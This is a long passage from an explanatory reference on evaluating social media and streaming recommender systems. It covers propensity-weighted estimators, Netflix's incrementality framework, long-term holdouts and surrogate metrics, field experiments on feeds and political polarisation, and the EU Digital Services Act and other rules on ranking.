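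The observed click rate is 18.4% (184 out of 1,000 impressions). The corrected rate is 12% (240 out of 2,000 users), which is the true average. The drama's high click rate came partly from the model's good targeting.

If the system never shows an item, its clicks and its exposure probability are both zero, so dividing clicks by exposure probability gives 0/0, which is undefined. The logs would look the same whether 1% or 50% of users would have clicked on it.

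The method is also unreliable for items the system rarely shows. Suppose B's exposure share drops to 0.004, or four impressions in 1,000. The corrected figure is still 100 on average, but one click now counts as 250. Most of the time B gets no clicks, so its corrected figure is zero. Analysts often limit these swings by setting a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01, one click counts as 100, but the corrected figure averages 40, well below the true value of 100.

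Exploration traffic provides the missing observations. If the platform chooses between A and B with equal probability for 5% of impressions, B gets at least 25 of every 1,000 impressions on average. Weighting each click by the inverse of the item's probability of being shown then counts one click on B as 40 at most. The platform must record each probability when it shows the item, because analysts can't reliably reconstruct it once the model has changed. The drawback is that some users see items they are predicted to like less.

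### Netflix's counterfactual framework

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses these corrections across several recommenders. Raw clicks reflect both a title's appeal and the model's decisions about where to place it and who sees it, so a good title can look weak because a new model places it badly. The framework's three principles are to separate content quality from model behaviour, correct for bias, and align measurements with long-term business value.

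It starts with exploration traffic and logged probabilities. The basic estimator is self-normalised inverse propensity scoring (SNIPS):

SNIPS = Σ(r × m / p) / Σ(m / p)

Here r is the reward, such as a click, and p is the logged probability of the choice the system made. The match value m measures how closely that choice agrees with what the policy being evaluated would have done. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the result less volatile. Netflix compares two ranking policies by calculating SNIPS for each and taking the difference. It compares titles by measuring each one against others shown in the same position, then averaging over positions.

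The framework's main measure is incrementality, meaning how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed the next-best one instead. If people play a comedy 12% of the time when it takes the top slot, and would play the second-ranked drama 11% of the time there, the comedy adds only one percentage point. Netflix can estimate this without removing the comedy, because its exploration traffic sometimes puts the drama first. A "leave-one-out" calculation compares the normal policy with a hypothetical one that skips the comedy.

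That calculation becomes expensive when an item has to pass through several stages before anyone sees it. For those systems, Netflix uses a simpler formula:

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is the engagement an item adds when it is eligible to appear, and universality is the share of sessions in which it is eligible. For example, a hypothetical documentary adds 2 plays per 100 eligible sessions but is eligible in only 5% of sessions, so it adds 0.1 plays per 100 sessions overall. A quiz show that adds 0.4 plays per 100 eligible sessions and is eligible in half of all sessions adds 0.2 overall, which is more than the documentary even though the quiz show is easier to replace.

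Netflix estimates irreplaceability by comparing sessions with and without the item:

irreplaceability = Σ(T × r / p) / Σ(T / p) − Σ((1 − T) × r / (1 − p)) / Σ((1 − T) / (1 − p))

T is 1 if the item appeared and 0 if it didn't, and p is now the probability that it would appear. This is the Hájek estimator. Guo and colleagues also considered the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is unbiased under the usual assumptions but fluctuates more when probabilities are uneven.

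They first checked the leave-one-out method in a simulation with 1,000 items, where they could remove an item and measure the true loss. The estimates were close when the simulated recommender predicted users' tastes accurately, but less so as its predictions became noisier. They then tested the irreplaceability method on rows of titles that staff curate for the homepage. Netflix removed rows for some users in 11 A/B tests and measured the lost engagement. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in those losses (R² = 0.8212).

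This is a strong result, but it comes from only 11 tests. The team also tried several estimators before choosing Hájek. If they used the same tests to choose it, the reported agreement would somewhat overstate the estimator's accuracy.

In one production case, a monitor showed a sudden dip in the measured performance of one title while similar titles stayed fairly steady. Engineers traced the dip to mislabelled training data, in which some of the title's positive responses had been assigned incorrectly. A drop in raw views might have been mistaken for waning interest. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the monitor raised false alarms.

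The framework is much better at explaining engagement than at assessing whether it was worthwhile. Long-term value is one of its stated principles, but the A/B tests that validate the row estimates measure engagement, so a series that keeps people up until 3 a.m. could score very well. Curators are also expected to learn from the metric and produce better rows, which would create a new incentive to aim for whatever the metric rewards.

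### What short tests miss

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. Participants agreed that changes in ranking can take about a month to produce half their long-run effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test captures about 15% of it and a 14-day test about 28%.

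The experts didn't think effects often change direction. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. However, the workshop identified content quality as an area where reversals are more common, and many proposed fixes for harmful feeds involve quality signals. The evidence is also incomplete because platforms usually stop obviously bad changes early, so they rarely see the long-run effects of those changes.

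Small losses can also add up. If 50 launches each reduce some measure of well-being by 0.1%, no individual test is likely to detect the drop, but together they reduce the measure by about 5%.

Spillovers, which may have shrunk the measured effect in the sleep-reminder experiment, can hide an effect completely. Suppose a new ranking encourages angry comments, which everyone can see. Users see 10 angry comments a day when nobody has the new version and 14 when everyone does. In a test on half of all users, both groups might see about 12, so the measured difference would be zero. Platforms can reduce spillovers by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same version, as Indeed did with employers' accounts, but the results are less precise because there are fewer independent units.

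Creators' responses are even harder to test. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN Business that the company tried various versions of MSI before launch. But publishers and political parties later moved towards angrier content because the live system rewarded it, and a small test would have given them little reason to change.

### Long-running holdouts

Holdouts have caught reversals that short tests would have missed. In a 2019 experiment called the "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook removed quality signals from some users' feeds. Impressions were up by about 0.4% after a month, but activity eventually fell, according to Sigerson and colleagues. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered. In both cases, a two-week test would have counted against the quality signals.

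Holdouts can also measure the combined effect of many teams' work, which might make the feed worse even when each team's own test has good results. An internal Facebook report from October 2019 found that cutting a harmful post's ranking by 90% could still leave it near the top, because other code had amplified some posts hundreds of times, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. A post amplified 300-fold and then cut by 90% still has 30 times its original score.

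*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studies a 60-day holdout at Netflix in early 2025 that included 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the old recommender, while the other group received every update as it launched. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%.

The team also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all titles' shares. Two titles with equal shares give 0.5, while an 80–20 split gives 0.68. The updates lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, mostly by shifting attention from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The least popular half of the catalogue gained very little.

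This doesn't refute the simulations in which recommenders concentrated demand, because Netflix compared newer recommendations with slightly older ones, whereas the simulations compared following recommendations with ignoring them. Netflix users finished more titles overall, but a smaller share of the titles they started kept them watching for 30 minutes, which may be a sign of lower quality. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations prompted people to try extra titles they were less sure about, but they couldn't determine from their checks whether the new choices were better or worse.

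Even a very long holdout can't isolate the creator loop, because both groups choose from the same pool of content. If a feed makes creators angrier, people in the holdout see angrier posts too. Holdouts are also expensive to maintain. Companies generally choose which ones to run, although regulators could require them.

### Substitutes for long-term results

Platforms can't run every test for months, so they use early substitute metrics, called surrogates, to predict long-term outcomes. The simplest surrogate is the short-term value of the same metric, such as daily use in the first week as a guide to daily use six months later. The experts at the workshop said this is often hard to improve on. It works poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, and for revenue when a change makes money now but drives people away later.

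More elaborate surrogates combine several early signals. A platform can use ordinary user data to learn how much weight to give each signal. But people with more free time may both watch more this week and remain users longer, which makes it look as if extra viewing causes them to stay. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such data often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

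Past experiments are a better source, but chance can mislead here too. If one test group happens to contain keener users, both its early clicks and its later retention will be high. Clicks and retention would therefore be correlated even across experiments that changed nothing. Analysts can remove this chance correlation by splitting each experiment's users at random, then comparing clicks in one half with retention in the other.

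*PROXIMA* (2026) describes a study of 200 Netflix A/B tests, with 1,098 test arms, in which surrogate predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with results at 63 days. The precision of launch decisions was 79%, so the later results wouldn't have supported about one in five of the launches recommended using the surrogate. Both figures are possible because most changes don't qualify for launch by either measure. For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes qualify on the surrogate, 21 of those could fail on the later results and 29 others could qualify, and the two measures would still agree on 950 changes, or 95%.

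Sixty-three days is a short time for detecting many harms. Surrogates also predict whatever long-term outcome the company selects, usually retention or revenue. They can keep a team from losing users next year to gain clicks this week, but retention is a weak measure of how good a feed is, and a surrogate for it has the same weakness.

### How teams game their own metrics

Teams can get a change past a launch review without improving the product. A team that tests 20 useless variants at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false success. A team can also run a test too small to trigger a lax guardrail, or report less uncertainty than it should, which *Neutral Is Not Free* calls "optimistic variance reporting". The paper proposes that review boards require a standard calibration based on the platform's past experiments.

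Teams can also start optimizing for the surrogate itself. A participant at the workshop gave the example of a platform where use on day 7 had predicted use on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a better reason to stay. Sigerson and colleagues therefore warn against using a surrogate in a different kind of experiment from those used to develop it. Neither paper documents a named team misusing a surrogate in these ways.

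Exhibits from the Google trial show pressure to do something similar. Emails from Google (2023) show that in February 2019, staff drafted a goal of raising commercial search queries above their organic growth by 2021. In an email that May, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, an employee asked colleagues whether to reconsider rolling back a change, or whether "scrappy tactical tweaks" to ranking or page layout could increase queries. In another exhibit from Google (2023), a colleague replied that a rollback would be costly, and asked how much harm to user experience, long-term retention and team motivation was acceptable for a short-term gain.

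Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, understood that a team could easily game the number of queries, since people search more when the results are worse. "We could increase queries quite easily in the short term in user negative ways," he wrote in a 2019 draft email, giving the example of turning off spelling correction. He testified that he never sent the email and that Google would never have done such things, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The exhibits show staff looking for quick ways to raise the metric, but not that Google deliberately made search worse. Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was too involved with ads* reports that Google later replaced the raw query count with a metric based on groups of queries. The new metric was probably harder to inflate, because three searches for one answer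 would no longer necessarily count as three successes.

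## What can outside experiments prove, and at what cost?

Companies mostly test their feeds against metrics they already track, so outside researchers have had to test whether a feed makes people dislike their political opponents. They usually study this as affective polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of rival parties. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

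### What each method can show

| Method | What researchers can establish | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the ranking responds to a particular behaviour | How people react to the feed |
| Donated data | What volunteers saw | Whether the ranking or the volunteers' own choices explain it |
| Paying users to switch feed settings | The effect of the platform's own ranking on volunteers | Which part of the ranking caused it |
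| Browser extensions that alter feeds | The effect of a specific change on volunteers | Effects on phone apps, or on the people who make the posts |
| Experiments run with the platform | The effect of a specific change, on phones as well as computers | Anything the platform declines to test |

Researchers control everything a test account does. For example, they could run two identical accounts, make one linger on diet videos, and attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to the lingering. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used automated accounts to audit Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. It also describes an earlier audit by Duskin and colleagues, who found that networks built from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions were less politically uniform than those built through social endorsement, and less likely to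 share false election stories. But real users choose among suggestions, so their networks may look different.

Donated data comes from real people, but someone whose feed is full of angry posts may just follow angry accounts. Researchers can address this problem by collecting two feeds from the same person, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. The volunteers may still be unusual, since few people agree to share their feeds. In a 2023 study of X, only 784 of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey ran an extension that recorded their feeds, though the researchers offered extra pay.

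A browser extension can turn this kind of observation into an experiment. When a participant opens a social media site, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server. Software there scores the posts and returns them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The control group's posts also go through the server but come back unchanged, so any delay affects both groups equally. The platform doesn't have to agree, but the extension works only in a desktop browser.

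### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest set of experiments with a platform's cooperation ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. According to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor results. The academics had the final say over the papers. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the outside academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

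For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their affective polarisation, knowledge of the news and voter turnout did not change detectably.

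Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) recruited 23,377 Facebook users for *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the treatment group's feeds demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that appeared to share the user's politics. These sources made up 53.7% of the control group's feed and 36.2% of the treatment group's. The treatment group engaged with like-minded posts less in total, but was more likely to engage with each one it saw.

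None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably. The experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones.

Other experiments in the project also found little effect on polarisation. Removing reshared posts cut the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%, according to Prithvi Iyer, but didn't measurably reduce polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

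### The dispute over emergency ranking changes

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The control group's algorithmic feed therefore changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

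Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues checked this conclusion against a separate Meta dataset of news links from more than a thousand sources. In that dataset, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, then recovered.

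By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain nearly half of the gap between the two feeds, or less, since they covered only the later part of the experiment. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59. If the emergency changes cut that share by 24%, it would otherwise have been about 78, still 22% below the chronological feed. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated the news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by users with two or more misinformation reports.

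The 24% figure comes from a comparison over time without a control group, so changes in the news after the election may also have contributed. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

The critique weakens the finding on attitudes less. Facebook's usual feed might have affected people differently from a chronological one, but the critique provides no evidence that it would have. The critique also applies less to the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed and presumably received most of the emergency changes. The comparison between them is still fair, although it covers an unusual few months.

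Bagchi and colleagues also point out that the academics registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't have to register changes to their ranking. A company that knows it is under study could improve its feed until the researchers leave. There is no evidence that Meta made the emergency changes for this reason, and fear of post-election misinformation is enough to explain them.

### Moving hostile posts on X

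In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

In summer 2024, 1,256 American users completed one of two parallel experiments. After three days of normal feeds, the first experiment moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds for a week. The second inserted extra hostile posts at random positions in its treatment group's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

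| | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Anger, in short surveys within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in short surveys within the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Neither estimate of the change in warmth is very precise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as predicted, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single result. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

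The comparison doesn't show whether hostility alone was responsible. A third of the political posts people saw at the start counted as hostile, so moving those down probably also reduced the amount of politics in the feed. Participants were also unusually political, because the researchers required at least 5% of their feed to be about politics or social issues.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts down, but their experiment was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a platform. People in the treatment group liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, but Kuaishou considered a 0.1% gain in viewing time worthwhile. An earlier extension-based experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did find causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement,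 according to the team that ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a later and larger experiment.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking without the company's involvement. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on and the effect of turning it off.

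Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had almost no effect on these views. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty.

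Recorded feeds help explain the shift. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also contained 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is why turning it off did so little, and that the same mechanism could explain the 2020 results on Facebook, where users were already on the algorithmic feed when the experiment began. Finding that turning the algorithm off changed nothing is therefore not good evidence that it never had an effect.

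Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and the shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. The study also covers X in summer 2023, before Musk endorsed Trump and the ranking changes of 2025 and 2026.

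### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge combined a competition to design better feeds with an experiment that tested five ranking algorithms, or "rankers". Three had won the competition, and the organisers chose the other two, using classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 American desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers assigned each person to one of the five rankers or to a control group, and used a browser extension to alter the feeds.

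| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that a classifier scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
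| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources on topics the user already read about | −0.044 standard deviations |

The analysis compares changes over time in the two groups:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose that during a bitter campaign, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other grows from 50 to 53 points in the control group and from 50 to 51.5 in the treated group. The effect is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 points, even though both groups became more polarised. The actual estimate for all five rankers combined was also a reduction of about 1.5 points, and the full polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards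 their own.

This effect is small, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. Polarisation was one of ten preregistered primary outcomes. If no ranker had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. All five rankers' estimates pointed towards less polarisation, which is encouraging. But the rankers share a control group, so an unusually polarised control group would have made all five appear to reduce polarisation.

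The harm to users' experience is statistically at least as clear as the benefits. Treated users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations) when asked about meaningful connections, useful learning and content that was bad for the world. Add News had the largest measured reduction in polarisation, but also the largest fall in reported experience (−0.068). It was meant to increase knowledge of the news but did not detectably do so.

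Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits the result on X but somewhat overstates those on Facebook and Reddit. The increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best one even for engagement.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, so the groups can still be compared. But the people who stayed may not represent users in general. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

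The team also ran into the proxy problem when building its own rankers. It dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because the classifier had mostly learned to detect long comments.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of treatment | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
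| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less content from like-minded sources on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm turned on or off | Seven weeks | None detected, though policy views moved |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or added on X | Seven days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit | Roughly three to four months by the final survey | Gap between the parties 1.5 points smaller |

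These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the largest effect in the Challenge was 0.044. If demoting like-minded sources had as large an effect as the Challenge's best ranker, it would probably have been too small for the Facebook experiment to detect.

The experiments also affected very different amounts of political content. The median American Facebook user's feed in 2020 was about 7% political, and a little over half of that came from like-minded sources. Cutting those sources by a third would remove about one political post in every 80 items. The experiment on X moved nearly all hostile political posts out of easy reach. These made up about 11% of the feed, so the change affected about one item in ten. The definitions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but this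 gap could explain much of the difference in results.

Chronological order is an especially imprecise treatment because it changes several things at once. On Facebook, it increased untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. If both kinds of content affect how people feel about their opponents, the effects of the two changes could partly cancel out.

The Challenge lasted much longer than the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, yet its estimate is no larger. Some of the effect may fade with time, but the experiments also differed in how much of participants' use they could alter. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a web browser, so the extension could reach all of their use. The Challenge accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, and it couldn't alter what they saw on their phones. The estimates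 also measure different outcomes, with one measuring warmth towards the other party and the other measuring the gap between the two parties.

All five experiments treated scattered individuals, while their friends and the people they followed mostly kept their usual feeds. A simple way to write the effect of launching a new ranking for everyone is:

full effect = effect of my own feed + effect of everyone else's feed changing

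Experiments on individuals estimate only the first term. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the second term would add to the benefit, because less polarised people share less polarising material and creators would adapt to the new incentives. This is plausible, but creators might also game the new ranking, for example by learning which phrases the classifier scores as compassionate.

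Several members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on the social network Bluesky choose or create feeds of this kind. It could show whether such feeds still work once real creators respond to them. However, people who pick a depolarising feed probably differ from those who don't, so the team would still need to randomise something to measure the feed's effect.

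### What this evidence costs

In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* estimated that testing one ranker would cost about $50,000, counting only participant recruitment and payment. The project's later *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* put the total cost at almost $1 million, or nearly $200,000 for each of the five rankers. Software accounted for over $400,000 of that total.

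Recruitment was the other large expense. The team had budgeted $20 to get each participant to install the extension, but social media advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation during the election campaign, so it used market research firms instead. More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, and about 7,000 had become participants by the midpoint count, at $60 to $65 each. Recruitment therefore cost roughly $88,000 per ranker, including its share of the control group. The organisers think they could halve the cost per participant next time, partly by using the same group of people for several studies.

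Smaller effects require much larger samples. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, about 1,500 people per ranker would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.03 with the same design would take about eleven times as many people:

1,500 × (0.1 / 0.03)² ≈ 16,700 people per ranker

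At $60 to $65 each, that is about $1 million per ranker, excluding software costs. The Challenge could detect a smaller effect than planned partly because it pooled all five rankers. But it could not confidently tell the rankers apart, and a platform choosing between them would want to know which works best.

Outside experiments also take a long time to produce published results. The Challenge's organisers hoped for initial results in December 2024 but published them in March 2026, 13 months after the experiment ended. The first 2020 election papers appeared in July 2023, 31 months after those experiments ended, and Facebook had already begun to change how it ranked political content by then. The delay for the study of X's algorithm was 29 months. Results from a small, short study can come out much sooner. Piccardi and colleagues released a preprint in the same year as their experiment, and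 journal publication followed in 2025.

### Which decisions can wait?

Decisions about urgent harms can't wait two years for an experiment. Meta introduced the 2020 emergency changes around an election, for example, and their apparent effect on news exposure ended within about four months. An experiment like the Challenge would have finished long after the decision to keep or remove them.

Decisions about lasting features of a feed, such as whether the law should require a chronological option, can wait longer because they don't depend on this month's ranking weights. The 2020 experiments are useful for that decision because they show that a chronological feed could reduce incivility while increasing untrustworthy content. They also measured a side effect that wouldn't appear in Facebook's own engagement logs. According to Prithvi Iyer, people who were switched to chronological feeds spent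 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so some of them had replaced one algorithmic feed with another.

Only experiments of this kind can show whether a feed changes people's political views, their trust in others or their feelings about opponents. Platforms don't record these things unless they ask users, and without a control group nobody can separate the feed's effect from an election campaign's. Even then, the result applies only to one version of a feed in one period. Legal access to platform data makes it easier for researchers to see what people were shown, but it doesn't let them assign feeds at random.

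A slow experiment can also identify a measure that is quick to check. If hostile political posts make people colder towards their opponents, the share of such posts in feeds is a reasonable figure to check every week without repeating the attitude surveys. The evidence for that link so far comes mainly from one week of treatment among politically engaged X users during an election summer, so another experiment would be worth funding before anyone relies on it.

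## What must platforms assess by law, and what have the audits shown?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their ranking systems at least once a year, reduce those risks, and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. The European Commission and national regulators supervise them. The regulators' joint body, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), reviewed the risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines for the year to February 2026.

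### Six duties and the evidence they produce

| Duty | What it can reveal about a ranking model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | The main factors that decide what users see, and why some matter more than others | Always available in the terms and conditions |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company's own view of how its ranking might contribute to harm | Yearly, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
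| Mitigation (Article 35) | The changes the company has made to reduce those risks | A continuous duty, reported yearly |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | An outside firm's opinion on compliance with each duty | Yearly |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | A second feed to compare with the personalised one | Always available |
| Data access (Article 40) | Internal data, and explanations of how the system works and how the company tests it | When a regulator or approved researcher asks |

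Article 27 doesn't require platforms to list every parameter or disclose any weights, according to *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. X therefore went further than the article requires when it published its weights in August 2026.

Article 34 covers four groups of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, well-being and minors, including gender-based violence. PPC Land notes that companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects all of these risks, and keep the supporting documents for three years. Article 35 lists possible remedies, including testing and adapting the recommender.

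Suppose the invented platform from the start of this reference raises the weight of a comment from 1 to 10. If comments are a main factor in its ranking, its terms must already mention them, but users won't learn that the weight has changed. The company must assess the change before launch only if it counts as a new functionality with a critical impact, and the Act defines neither term. The company could reasonably argue that a new weight adjusts an existing feature, and leave it for the next yearly assessment.

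The audit comes even later. X's first audit covered the year from 24 August 2023 (X, 2024), and platforms had until 28 November 2024 to publish their first reports, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. The public could therefore have waited 15 months to read about a change made on the first day of the audited year.

The option without profiling is often a poor alternative. Szymielewicz explains in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that these feeds are usually chronological or based on what is popular, that the largest platforms don't make them the default, and that many people who try them switch back. Companies can then claim that users prefer engagement ranking, when users have only rejected one weak alternative. In the 2020 Facebook experiments, the chronological feed also contained more untrustworthy content, which suggests that regulators shouldn't assume the alternative is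 safer.

Data access could produce the most detailed evidence. Under Article 40, regulators can ask a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and under Article 72 the Commission can order access to the algorithms themselves. Approved researchers have been able to request non-public data for studies of systemic risk since 29 October 2025. Freshfields lists several obstacles: regulators' requests must be necessary for checking compliance, companies can object on grounds of trade secrets and users' privacy, and technical documents are hard to understand in isolation. Few studies using the data requested by researchers could have appeared yet, but the European Board for Digital Services expects such studies to inform its future reports.

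### Rules in the UK, China and the United States

Other governments regulate ranking more narrowly or more directly. The table summarises the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 and the children's codes that the regulator, Ofcom, issued under it; China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation; California's SB 976; and New York's SAFE for Kids Act.

| Place | Main duties on feeds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
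| UK | Assess risks to children, and keep content such as pornography and the promotion of self-harm out of their feeds | Children's duties in force since July 2025 |
| China | Review algorithms regularly, avoid designs that induce addiction, offer a way to switch off personalised recommendations, and register influential algorithms with the state | In force since March 2022 |
| California | Obtain a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from the user's data | The statute sets January 2027 for the start of age checks |
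| New York | Obtain a parent's consent before giving an under-18 an "addictive feed" | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules |

The UK requires a new assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation, which is probably a lower bar than the EU's "critical impact". The UK has no compulsory yearly audit, although Ofcom can order a report from an outside expert and has proposed metrics for testing changes to feeds. In China, a company whose service can shape public opinion must file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch, so the state gets information about the system much sooner than under a yearly audit. But the same rules require platforms to promote content that fits "mainstream" values, so the regulator also influences what the feed favours.

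The American laws require little evidence about ranking models because they restrict personalised feeds for minors rather than making companies study those feeds. NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, challenged California's law under the First Amendment, arguing that choosing and ordering posts is speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the limit on feeds stand. It reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a platform's own message while others may not, so a court would have to examine how each one works. The ruling left individual companies free to bring their own challenges.

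### What the first auditors tested

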